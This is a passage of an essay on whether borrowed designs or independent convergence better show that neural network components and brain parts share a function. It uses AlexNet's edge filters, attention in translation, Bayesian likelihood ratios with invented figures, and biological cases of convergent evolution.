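# Borrowed designs and independent convergence as evidence that artificial and natural systems share a function

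## Four ways an artificial component can come to resemble a natural one

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples, and researchers often describe their parts in words from psychology and neuroscience. These parts came to resemble their natural counterparts in different ways. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) built a translation program that computes a weighted average of its records of the source words before producing each new word, and they described this step as a mechanism of attention. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network to sort photographs by the objects in them. Many filters in its first layer came to detect edges at particular angles, as some cells in a cat's visual cortex do, although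 nobody had built edge detectors into the program.

Borrowed designs and independent convergence both suggest functional similarity, meaning that the artificial and natural components do the same job in their systems, whatever they are made of or called. Scientists and philosophers disagree about how much the origin of a resemblance should count for or against that conclusion.

### Units, layers and training

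A neural network consists of units joined by weighted connections. As Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, explain, a typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve or threshold. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, its output is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where each w is a weight, b is an adjustable offset and f is the curve. For inputs of a given overall strength, the sum is largest when the pattern of inputs matches the pattern of weights, so the weights work as a template for whatever the unit detects. Units that receive the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer serve as inputs to the next. A network is deep when more than one layer lies between its input and its output.

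Training sets the weights, which start at random values. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network and measures the error with a formula called the cost or loss. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with another batch. Engineers therefore choose the layout of the network, the examples and the loss, but not the individual weights. There may be millions of weights, and usually nobody can foresee what a given unit will end up detecting. This is why researchers can discover resemblances in a trained network that nobody designed.

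The layout of a convolutional network suits images. Each unit takes its input from a small patch, and a sheet of units applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position. This produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. A pooling step then keeps the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so the pattern's exact position matters less. Later layers repeat the procedure on the resulting maps. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, dates the rise of these networks to 2012, when AlexNet, an eight-layer network by Krizhevsky and colleagues, far outperformed earlier programs on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories.

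### The four routes

In the simplest case, two components share only a label. The translation program scores each source word for how well it fits the point the translation has reached, converts the scores to positive weights that sum to one, and uses those weights in its average. Bahdanau and colleagues introduce the word "attention" as an intuitive description of this arithmetic. They also call the part that computes the scores an alignment model, which is a term from translation research rather than psychology, and the program would have produced the same translations under either name.

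An engineer may instead copy a structure. Lindsay traces convolutional networks back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found two main types of cell in the primary visual cortex of cats. Simple cells respond to a light or dark bar at a particular angle and position, while complex cells tolerate small shifts in its position, probably because each receives input from several simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima used this arrangement in a working model, the Neocognitron, which repeats a pairing of S-cells and C-cells, named after the biological types, several times. The filters and pooling steps of today's convolutional networks still follow this pattern. Other borrowings include recurrent connections, which feed activity back into a network, and units that emit brief spikes; *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) lists both among the common notions of brain-likeness.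 Design inspiration is the general term for taking a name, an idea or a structure from psychology or neuroscience when building a system.

A resemblance that the engineer built in cannot count as a finding about the network. Lindsay therefore requires a convolutional network to match the visual system in further, "non-engineered ways" before anyone concludes that the two perform similar computations. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues more bluntly that a similarity which "reflects a design decision, not an emergent property" hardly supports a claim of deeper similarity.

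Training data can also carry a human pattern into a network without any engineer intending it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the usual first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text. People wrote most of that text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) observes that such a model has causal contact with the world only through earlier uses of language. If the writers shared some habit of reasoning, a model that predicts their sentences well will tend to reproduce it. Many developers then train the model further using human judgments of its answers, so human preferences also shape the network.

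The remaining route is convergence, in which selection or training leads two systems that face a similar problem to similar solutions. The edge-detecting filters are the standard example. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) reports that networks trained on images all tend to learn first-layer features that resemble blobs of colour or Gabor filters, which are small patches of light and dark stripes that respond to edges at one angle. This seems to happen regardless of the exact loss function or set of natural images used.

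Discovered convergence is the wider term for any similarity to a natural system that arises through training or selection without a designer putting it in. A human habit of reasoning in a language model can meet this definition even though its source is human. Independence must therefore be measured separately, as the degree to which the process that produced one system had no access to the other system or its products. It is low for the language model and much higher for the edge filters.

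*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) stresses that brains and artificial networks have very different histories. Reproduction and survival shaped brains, which run on a tight energy budget and change their connections by local rules. Networks minimise an explicit loss on digital hardware, using a procedure with no direct biological counterpart. The paper also raises a sceptic's reply that both kinds of system receive similar images and solve similar recognition problems, so a match should be unsurprising. The reply is fair, but it describes independent convergence more than it refutes it, since such convergence requires a shared problem. The reply doesn't settle whether the problem determines the mechanism or only a few of its visible features.

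AlexNet combines all four routes, so the origin of each resemblance has to be settled part by part. Krizhevsky and colleagues call each unit a neuron. Units are partly based on early theories of the nerve cell, but the engineers copied less than the name suggests. A unit passes on a number, while most neurons send spikes. A unit can also excite some of its targets and inhibit others, whereas under Dale's law a biological neuron has the same chemical action at all its connections. The filters and pooling steps derive from the cells that Hubel and Wiesel described. The last layer has one unit for each category, and people chose the categories and labelled the photographs, so any agreement between that layer and the way humans sort objects owes much to the labels. Only the edge detectors in the first layer are a plausible case of convergence, and even they were learned from photographs that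 people had taken, mostly with an object in the middle of the frame.

### Three senses of "function"

A heart pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound, but only the pumping is its function. *Function and Teleology* uses this common example to introduce the question of what separates a function from a mere effect. Philosophers have given several answers, and three of them are relevant to machines.

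One view is that a component gets its function from its designer's intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of artifacts, Karen Neander holds that a made object has a function as soon as its designer selects it in the belief or hope that it will have a certain effect. Someone who drives in a nail with the heel of a shoe thereby gives the heel that function. The intended function of the attention step was to let the program avoid compressing a whole sentence, however long, into a list of numbers of fixed length. A prototype can opener that opens nothing is still for opening cans, so an intention cannot by itself establish what a component does. Designers' intentions also don't extend to single weights. AlexNet's designers wanted accurate labels and had no purpose in mind for any particular filter. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) treats the designers' intentions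 as the simple answer to where an AI system's purpose comes from, then considers alternatives, including that the purpose is whatever promotes the system's own survival.

A part's selected function depends on its history and is the effect that explains why the part is there. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, not because of the sound they made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces this account through Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Neander. Justin Garson has extended it from reproduction to differential retention within a single lifetime, so it can also cover what a brain learns. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the same reasoning to language models, taking the function of a configuration of weights to be its role in reducing the loss during training.

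The parallel with natural selection is loose in one respect. Evolution keeps or discards variants that arose without regard to their usefulness, whereas ordinary training calculates which way to move each weight. Kriegeskorte and Golan describe a training method closer to evolution, which makes random changes to the weights and keeps those that help, but they note that it is usually inefficient. In ordinary training, a component still persists because of an effect it had, as the account requires, but that effect can be hard to identify. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* doubts that next-token prediction gives a model any function directed at things in the world, as opposed to the text about them.

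Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole, regardless of its history or anyone's intentions. On this causal-role account, the heart's function is its contribution to delivering oxygen, and a piston's is its contribution to moving a car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the account leaves no room for malfunction, so a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood lacks that function rather than failing to perform it. This limitation matters little for comparing machines with brains, because the comparison concerns what the parts do, not what they ought to do.

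A component's causal role is nonetheless difficult to establish. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate three findings that are easily confused. Researchers may be able to read information from a component even if the rest of the system never uses that information. Disabling the component may change the system's behaviour, which shows that the component matters but not what it does. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, but permanently damaging it causes only a temporary deficit, because the sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits. Artificial networks pose a similar problem because later components can partly compensate for the loss of an earlier one. Hu and colleagues argue that to show a causal role, researchers must state what operation they think the component performs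 and predict which later quantities an intervention will change and which it will not.

An edge filter in AlexNet has no intended function of its own. Its selected function is whatever it did that reduced errors in labelling photographs, and its causal role is to pass on a signal that there is an edge at a certain angle in a certain place. Two components are functionally similar to the extent that their causal roles are similar, and from here on "function" without a qualifier means causal role.

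### Homology and analogy

Biologists have long classified resemblances by origin. Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. A human arm, a horse's foreleg, a whale's flipper and a bat's wing have the same basic arrangement of bones because all four animals descend from one four-limbed ancestor. The limbs are now used for grasping, running, swimming and flying. Analogy, in the biological sense, is similarity that evolved separately in different lineages, usually under similar demands. Bats and insects both fly, but their last common ancestor had no wings, and an insect's wing contains no bones.

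Two organs can be both homologous and analogous. Bat and bird wings are homologous as forelimbs, because both groups inherited the limb from a common ancestor, and analogous as wings, because the groups evolved flight separately. A claim of homology or analogy is therefore incomplete unless it names the feature being compared. The same is true of claims about AlexNet, because its layout and its filters have different origins.

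Networks and brains have no common ancestor, so the biological terms "analogy" and "homology" apply to them only by extension. Convergence under the demands of a task corresponds to analogy. Copied structures and patterns absorbed from human data are closer to homology, because the likeness passed from one system to the other. The correspondence is imperfect because an engineer can copy a part for what it does, whereas descendants inherit a limb regardless of how they use it.

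### The competing views

There are four competing views on what the origin of a resemblance reveals about causal role. The first is that convergence between independent systems is the best evidence that two components do the same job, because a match that nobody arranged would otherwise be improbable. Others argue that borrowed names and structures count as evidence too, since engineers tend to borrow what they have reason to think works. A third view, from comparative biology, is that shared descent is the better guide, because relatives inherit the underlying machinery along with the visible likeness. Sceptics hold that convergence shows less than it seems to, because similar tasks and data can produce similar-looking parts in systems that work differently.

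These conclusions all concern causal role, but the arguments for them start from different places. The case for convergence starts from selected function. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) finds that models match human brain activity more closely as their performance improves, even without neurobiological constraints, and takes this as a sign that some computational solutions may be universal. The case for borrowing starts from intended function. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) supports it with the history of AI, finding some kind of brain inspiration behind most breakthroughs, but also a long record of failed attempts. Arguments from descent rely on ancestry and on what a part did for the ancestors that passed it on. The sceptical case relies only on causal role. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that brains and networks share some representations, but cites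 systematic differences between perceptual systems as evidence against the stronger claim that all good ones converge on the same picture of the world.

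## The case that independent convergence is the strongest evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and the likelihood ratio measures how much more. For a resemblance between an artificial component and a natural one, the ratio is

P(similarity | shared function) ÷ P(similarity | no shared function)

where P stands for probability and the bar means "given". A ratio of 1 makes no difference to the hypothesis that the two components do the same job. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more the resemblance supports that hypothesis. Advocates of convergence argue that the ratio is high for a match that nobody planned and close to 1 for a match that somebody put there.

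By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. A likelihood ratio of 20 raises those odds to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. Each row starts from a 20% probability that the two components share a function.

| Origin of the resemblance | Probability of the resemblance if the function is shared | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of shared function afterwards |
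|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Copied structure | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Pattern absorbed from human data | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Unplanned match | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 83% |

Bahdanau and colleagues could have called their weighted average "attention" whether or not it does the job of human attention, so the name has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence of a shared function. This holds only if the choice of name didn't depend on what the component does, which people who regard borrowed names as evidence would deny.

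Fukushima copied his network's layout from visual cortex, so the two layouts would have been similar however the network worked. The resemblance is still slightly more probable if the two systems share a function, because engineers tend to keep a copied part that turns out to be useful. Similarly, a language model will probably reproduce the habits of reasoning in its training text, whatever goes on inside it.

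AlexNet's edge detectors resemble those in the visual cortex, though nobody planned the match. The weights could have settled into a vast number of other patterns, most of which would look nothing like the visual cortex, so the match is improbable unless something common to the two systems produced it. Even if the systems share a function, a match is far from certain, because two components can do the same job and look different. An unplanned match is still good evidence of a shared function because it would so rarely occur without one. A copied structure is more likely to match, but that is true whether or not the systems share a function.

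For the same reason, failing to find an unplanned match is only weak evidence against shared function. With these numbers, the probability of finding no match is 0.6 if the function is shared and 0.98 if it is not, so a failed search lowers the probability of shared function only from 20% to about 13%.

The result is very sensitive to the 0.02 probability of an accidental match. If that probability were 0.2, the ratio would be 2 and the final probability 33%. Most of the dispute about convergence concerns how to estimate the probability of an accidental match.

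### Repeated matches and wide searches

Several matches can make a much stronger case than one. If two matches each have a ratio of 20 and are independent, the combined ratio is 400, which raises the probability of a shared function from 20% to 99%. The matches are independent if learning of one doesn't change the probability of the other, both when we assume the function is shared and when we assume it isn't.

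Matches in similar networks usually fail this condition. Suppose researchers find edge detectors in one network and then train another with the same layout on the same photographs. They should expect edge detectors in the second network whether or not the function is shared, perhaps with probability 0.95 if it is and 0.9 if it isn't. The second match has a ratio of only 1.06, and the two together have a ratio of about 21. The many image-trained networks with edge detectors therefore provide far fewer independent matches than there are networks.

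Biologists face the same problem with related species. Ten species that inherited a trait from one ancestor count as one case of its evolution, not ten. Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, points out that recognising convergence therefore requires a family tree, which shows whether each lineage evolved the trait independently.

A wide search weakens the evidence in another way. Suppose a researcher compares one brain area with ten layers in each of five networks, and a layer with a different function has a 2% chance of matching by accident. If the fifty comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one accidental match is

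1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If one of the fifty layers shares the area's function, and has a 0.4 chance of showing it, the probability of at least one match rises to about 0.78. The likelihood ratio for "we found a match somewhere" is 0.78 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.2, which is no better than the ratio for a copied structure. With ten comparisons it would be about 2.7. Trying several measures of similarity also lowers the ratio, but by less when the comparisons overlap and so tend to succeed or fail together. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by deciding beforehand which layer should match which area, or by choosing the best layer on one set of images and testing it on another.

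The biological literature has a similar weakness. Speed and Arbuckle (2016), in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, warn that the more characteristics biologists compare, the more likely they are to find convergence in some of them. They also find the literature strongly biased towards demonstrations of convergence. Some features have so few possible forms that accidental matches are common even without a wide search. Losos gives the example of DNA, where each position can hold only one of four chemical letters, so unrelated species quite often acquire the same change by chance.

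### The no-miracles argument

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, apply this reasoning to convolutional networks that learn to recognise objects. Researchers have used the activity inside such networks to predict how neurons in a monkey's visual system respond to new images, in an early area (V1), an intermediate area (V4) and the late inferotemporal (IT) cortex. The networks were trained on labelled photographs, without recordings from neurons. Cao and Yamins argue that if the networks' task and general layout had nothing to do with those that shaped the brain, their success at predicting neurons' responses would be "a kind of miracle".

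The phrase comes from a debate about whether scientific theories are true. As *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) recounts, Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. A network is not a theory, so Cao and Yamins draw a different conclusion. They infer that a model's components correspond to parts of the brain, and that the ways those components depend on one another correspond to real causal dependencies there.

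Their example of a convincing prediction comes from the philosopher Ronald Giere. Watson and Crick proposed a structure for DNA, and the evidence was a pattern of light and dark spots on X-ray photographs. Scientists already knew enough about X-rays and molecules to judge that this pattern would very probably appear if the proposed structure was right, and would be unlikely if the real structure was not very similar to it. These two probabilities are the top and bottom of a likelihood ratio.

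Cao and Yamins hold that predicting neurons is difficult in Giere's sense because there are many orders of magnitude more ways to get the predictions wrong than right. They also compare the result to Maxwell's equations, which physicists built from measurements of electricity and magnetism, and which turned out to give the speed of light. In both cases, a model fitted to one thing correctly predicted another.

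Counting the possible errors is not enough, however, because they may not be equally probable. The network and the monkey receive the same images, so if a system responds differently to bright and dark pictures, or to cluttered and plain ones, its responses will partly match those of some neurons. The chance of a fairly good prediction without a shared function could therefore be much higher than one would expect from the number of possible errors.

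Colin Howson raised this kind of objection to the original argument. As Cao and Yamins report it, the argument needs the premise that a false theory would very probably fail, and calling accidental success a miracle does not establish that premise. Similarly, someone has to show that a network without the brain's functional organisation would probably predict neurons badly.

Cao and Yamins reply that researchers have tested this by trying to predict the same neurons with networks that had not learned the task, shallower networks and earlier models of vision. The researchers also used network layers that correspond to other brain areas, real neurons from other brain areas, and ideal-observer models, which have perfect information about certain properties of the objects shown. All of these predicted the neurons significantly worse than the appropriate layer of the trained network did. Cao and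 Yamins conclude that the prediction problem cannot be easy.

The controls are good evidence against some rival explanations. If a network's layout were enough to produce the match, untrained networks would do as well as trained ones. If any visual response to the same images were enough, the wrong layers and the wrong brain areas would do as well as the right ones. But the controls do not include a network that recognises objects equally well by a different mechanism. Such a network might also predict the neurons, and this matters because the denominator of the likelihood ratio covers every way the functions could differ. The controls also had some success, so only the gap between their scores and the trained network's is evidence for what training adds.

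Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, further objects that the argument commits the base-rate fallacy by ignoring how common true theories were to begin with. If only one theory in a thousand is approximately true, a success with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability of truth to only about 2%. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* rejects this criticism and treats the argument for realism as an appeal to the best explanation of success.

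The base-rate objection limits what a match can establish by itself, but it doesn't change the ranking in the worked example. An observation with a ratio of 20 raises any starting probability more than an observation with a ratio of 1.2. Nobody has a good way to calculate the starting probability for a network and a brain area that both contribute to recognising objects, but it is unlikely to be as low as one in a thousand.

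Cao and Yamins point out that the networks that predicted neurons best came from computer vision researchers who wanted to win image-recognition contests and knew hardly anything about neuroscience. These researchers had no reason to steer their networks towards the responses of monkey neurons. Cao and Yamins acknowledge that the networks' layout drew on neuroscience. The trained responses were therefore more independent of the brain than the layout was.

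### Convergence as evidence in biology

Biologists have used convergence to test explanations for much longer than neuroscientists have. *Convergence as Evidence* (Currie, 2013) analyses "analogous inferences", which project a pairing of a trait and an environment from one lineage to another. Currie argues that convergences, where they exist, are central to confirming adaptive hypotheses, which explain a trait by the advantage it gave the organisms that had it.

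Currie's *Comparative Thinking in Biology* describes the reasoning in two steps. Biologists first use lineages in which a trait and an environment occur together to support a general model in which natural selection tends to produce that trait in that environment. They then apply the model to another lineage to infer the trait from the environment, or vice versa. For networks, the task replaces the environment and a component replaces the trait.

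Currie's *Ethnographic Analogy, the Comparative Method, and Archaeological Special Pleading* uses the example of *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human relative about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. Its brain was small even for its body. It may have descended from a small-brained early species, or from a larger species that shrank, as other mammals have on islands. The standard model of island dwarfing counted against shrinking. In that model, dwarfs are small because they stop growing sooner. Since the brain finishes growing before the body, a dwarf should have a relatively large brain, and the model predicted a brain twice the actual size.

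Eleanor Weston and Adrian Lister tested the model on other island dwarfs (two lineages of extinct pygmy hippopotamus and an extinct pygmy elephant), which did not follow the predicted trend either. The standard model was wrong for at least some mammals, so the small brain no longer ruled out dwarfing. Currie takes this to show only that dwarfing was possible in *Homo floresiensis*. A stronger conclusion would need more examples, particularly among primates.

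*Convergence as Evidence* suggests three methods for strengthening inferences from convergence. In a later discussion of *Homo floresiensis*, Currie says the strength of these inferences depends on how closely related the lineages are, how similar the relevant features are, and how many independent cases there are. He notes that his 2013 paper called relatedness "scope" and similarity "grain". An earlier thesis, *The Role of Analogy in Adaptive Explanation*, also recommends keeping to close relatives and testing a model on many cases, and says biologists can combine convergence with other kinds of evidence.

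Currie favours comparing close relatives, even though independence is what makes convergence persuasive, because lineages that develop in similar ways are more likely to respond to the same pressure in the same way. Marsupial predators have evolved dog-like skulls at least four times, but no known marsupial has evolved the skull of a cat, with its wide gap between the front teeth and the molars. One proposed explanation is that marsupial molars emerge one at a time from a single point on each side of the jaw, which may leave less room for specialised teeth. A model of skull evolution that works for placental mammals may therefore fail for marsupials in the same environment.

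Relatedness thus affects both parts of the likelihood ratio. Close relatives are more likely to match if they face the same demand, but they are also more likely to match for some other reason, such as a shared quirk of development. Brains and artificial networks have no common ancestor to explain a match, but there is also little reason to assume that they would respond to a demand in the same way. Copying the brain's layout partly makes up for this by giving the network a more similar starting point, but it also makes the network less independent.

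The relevant similarity also depends on how finely biologists describe the feature. Currie criticises a comparison between carrion beetles and hyenas, which count as convergent under the description "carrion-eater" although they scavenge in very different ways. Almost any two systems will match under a loose enough description, so such a match means very little. Currie also discusses the philosopher Paul Griffiths's worry that similarities from shared selection are shallow: "The deeper you dig the more things diverge." Currie expects exceptions. Speed and Arbuckle argue that convergence points to the tightest constraints when it extends to function and several layers of underlying form. For a network and a brain area, that would mean a match in what the components detect, how they combine their inputs and what later stages do with the result.

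### Convergence without selection for the trait

Losos defends convergence as evidence of adaptation, particularly when it occurs in species in similar environments. He warns, however, that a trait can converge without being the target of selection. Some cases are accidents, and others result from shared limits on the variants that development can produce. The number of toes on a salamander, for example, depends partly on the number of cells in the bud that grows into the limb. Many salamander species have gone from five toes to four because their bodies became smaller or their cells larger, either of which leaves fewer cells in the bud. If selection favoured small bodies in a particular habitat, the species there might all lose a toe, and a biologist could wrongly conclude that four toes were an advantage.

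A trait may also have evolved for one purpose and later become useful for another. Losos describes *Anolis bartschi*, a lizard whose flat head suits its life among rocks. Other lizards evolved flatter heads when they moved to rocky habitats, but this one inherited its flat head from ancestors that lived in trees.

Networks could produce misleading matches in similar ways. A feature might appear because the layout or the training procedure favours it, without affecting how well the network performs its task. It might also be a side effect of another feature that reduces errors. In either case, the feature could match the brain without having the selected function researchers attribute to it.

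Even a trait that selection did favour may serve different functions in different species. Large canine teeth probably evolved for catching prey in carnivores and for defence in some primates and hoofed mammals. Hawks use a hooked beak to seize and tear prey, while the Australian shrike-tit uses one to rip bark off trees in search of insects. Some similar-looking traits do not even give the same abilities. Webbed feet help some salamanders cling to smooth, wet surfaces, but many webbed species cannot do this.

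Similar pressures can also lead to different adaptations. Burrowing rodents dig with their forelegs, hind legs or teeth, depending on the species. Fish in the wrasse family produce the same suction with jaws of many shapes. These cases are the reason to set the probability of an unplanned match, given a shared function, well below 1. They also mean that a collection of matches is misleading unless researchers report the failures too.

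Losos recommends combining convergence with direct tests. Biologists can measure whether a trait improves performance and whether better performance helps the animal survive or reproduce. They can sometimes recreate the conditions in which the trait evolved. In Trinidad, John Endler moved guppies from pools with predators to pools upstream without them, and the guppies rapidly evolved brighter colours, as he had predicted. Such experiments are much easier with a network. Researchers can retrain it from random weights on a different task and see whether the feature still appears, or disable the feature and see what the network can no longer do.

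### From a shared constraint to a shared function

A match between independent systems is most directly evidence of a shared constraint, a demand or limit that pushed both towards the same feature. The constraint might come from the task, the images or the method of learning. The match does not by itself establish that the components do the same job, as the canine teeth and hooked beaks show.

In the worked example, every case without a shared function counted as a coincidence, which hid this distinction. A fuller version, again with invented numbers, separates two such cases.

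| Hypothesis | Probability before the match | Probability of the match if the hypothesis is true | Probability after the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared constraint and same job | 20% | 0.4 | 53% |
| Shared constraint but different jobs | 20% | 0.3 | 39% |
| No shared constraint or function | 60% | 0.02 | 8% |

The probability of a shared constraint rises from 40% to 92%. The probability of a shared function rises only from 20% to 53%, because the match barely distinguishes between the two hypotheses that include a constraint. The likelihood ratio for shared function has fallen from 20 to about 4.4, so the match is much weaker evidence than before, though still stronger than a label or a copied structure in the earlier example.

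*Convergence and Reducibility as Transferability Filters in Biomimetic Design* draws a related distinction for engineers who want to copy materials from nature. When many lineages have solved a problem in one way or another, the problem is evidently real, but an engineer can't infer that any particular solution will work in a new material. It is more informative when the lineages have converged on the same structure.

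To conclude that two components share a function, one also needs the premise that the constraint would seldom produce the same feature in a component with a different job. Cao and Yamins support such a premise with the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer and more similar solutions. They concede that chance and history may explain many features of the brain, and that evolution and training work under different limits. Their method assumes that strong selection in a stable environment shaped the features they want to explain, an assumption they describe as pragmatic.

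AlexNet's edge filters are good evidence that something about photographs, or about recognising the objects in them, favours edge detection in both networks and brains. Concluding that an edge filter and a cell in V1 have the same causal role requires a further premise, because that role depends on what the later stages of each system do with the signal.

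## The case that borrowed names and designs also carry evidence

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) complained that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the programs would have. He called names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL wishful mnemonics, a mnemonic being a name that reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent" (quoted in the post *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). He suggested that the researcher instead call the loop something like G0034 and see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

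Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, who recommended the essay to programmers 33 years later, notes that three of its pages discuss "is a", a label programmers put on links between entries such as "canary" and "bird". McDermott expected other fields to have faults just as bad. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) finds the habit still widespread and extends the complaint to tests. Researchers name a test after the skill they hope it measures, and headlines then say that computers read better than people, when a program has only scored higher than people on that test.

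The words "until proven innocent" allow for a defence of borrowed names. Engineers usually consider what a component does when they name it. If they use "memory" mostly for parts that store information, someone who sees the word has some reason to expect that the part does too. Once that person has read the code, the name adds no further evidence, because the code shows directly whether the part stores anything.

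### How "attention" entered machine translation

Before 2014, neural translation programs typically had two parts. An encoder read the sentence and compressed it into a list of numbers of fixed length, and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. These programs did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues made the encoder keep a separate record for each source word, which mainly describes that word and its neighbours. If the program gives the records relevance scores e₁, e₂ and so on, the weight of record j is

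αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) ÷ (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + …)

and the decoder receives the weighted average

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the records. The exponential function, exp, gives high scores a disproportionate share.

Suppose the program is translating "the man slept" into French and is about to produce the first word. French has several words for "the", and the choice depends on the noun, so the decoder needs information about "man" as well. The scores and records in this table are invented, and each record is a single number instead of the 2,000 the real program used.

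| Source word | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Record | Weight × record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 | 6.7 |
| man | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 20 | 4.8 |
| slept | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 60 | 5.4 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | 16.9 |

The decoder combines the 16.9 with the words it has already produced and chooses the next one. It then computes new scores, so "man" may get most of the weight when the decoder reaches "homme". If the three scores were equal, the result would be the plain average, 30. If one score were far higher than the others, the step would in effect copy a single record.

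Bahdanau and colleagues call their program RNNsearch and explain its weighted average as an expected value over the possible alignments between the two sentences. They use the word "attention" in one short passage and cite no studies of attention in people or animals. The closest precedent they discuss is a program that generated handwriting. It also weighted its input, but the weights could only move forwards through the text.

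Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless count RNNsearch among the programs that drew on ideas about attention in the brain. They say that engineers sometimes borrow from neuroscience without acknowledging it, so the missing references don't settle whether the idea was borrowed. But their description of attention in primates fits RNNsearch poorly. A primate's visual system concentrates on one region of a scene after another. Some image-recognition networks do something similar. They process part of the picture, update their internal state and select the next part to process, which limits the computation needed for large pictures. RNNsearch scores every source word before it produces each word of the translation. Its designers list this as a drawback that may limit the method on other tasks. Engineers therefore use "attention"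 both for a step that reduces computation by skipping most of the input and for one that adds computation by going through all of it repeatedly.

The name "attention" suggests that the component picks out the relevant words, which researchers can test. Bahdanau and colleagues checked this by displaying the weights for four sample sentences. In "European Economic Area", where French puts the noun first, the program correctly matched "zone" with "Area", skipping "European" and "Economic". This is good evidence that the component selects information, but the evidence doesn't depend on the name.

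### What a designer's intention establishes

People who defend borrowed names can appeal to the designer's intention, because engineers usually test whether a part serves its purpose and mostly publish the parts that pass. The intended purpose therefore gives some indication of what the part does.

The attention step worked as intended. Bahdanau and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale that runs up to 100. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the old design scored 17.8 and the new one 26.8. The new design scored 21.5 even when trained on sentences of at most 30 words. When trained on the longer sentences, it showed no decline on test sentences of 50 words or more, while the old design got much worse as sentences grew.

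The designers, however, only wanted to avoid making the encoder compress a whole sentence into one list. Their success supports the claim that the step lets the decoder fetch information from any part of the sentence, but not the further claim that the step does the job of human attention, because they did not test that.

An engineer who did set out to reproduce human attention could also fail. Mitchell complained of a similarly wide gap between purpose and achievement in tests. Reading tests are meant to measure reading, but when Mitchell wrote, programs were outscoring people on them while remaining far behind people in general reading ability. An intended function is therefore only a reason to look for a particular causal role.

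### What a copied design carries with it

A copied structure supports the defence better than a borrowed name does. Someone who copies a water pump accurately gets a working pump, even without understanding how it works. Likewise, a faithful copy of a brain mechanism would have the causal role of the original, at least if the parts around it were similar. This reply partly avoids the problem of the low likelihood ratio for copied structures, because if we know that the engineer copied the right operations, we have good reason to expect a shared function before we examine the resemblance.

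To explain which features they think are worth copying, Hassabis and colleagues use a scheme associated with David Marr, which separates a system's goal, the procedure it uses to reach that goal, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. They want to borrow goals and procedures, and regard the machinery as less relevant. This is a sensible choice for the defence, since a component's causal role depends much more on its procedure than on what it is made of.

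The argument then requires that neuroscientists have identified the brain's procedure correctly and that engineers have preserved it. Engineers have little reason to preserve it if a change improves performance. Hassabis and colleagues treat biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement", and they concede that past contributions "rarely involved a simple transfer of full-fledged solutions". More often, neuroscience gave AI researchers a question or a first lead.

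Dropout is a training technique that leaves out some of a network's units for each example. According to Hassabis and colleagues, the irregular firing of neurons motivated it. Dropout improves an artificial network's performance on new data. Irregular firing gave engineers a useful lead, but dropout's success doesn't show whether irregular firing has the same benefit in a brain, where it might have other effects or none.

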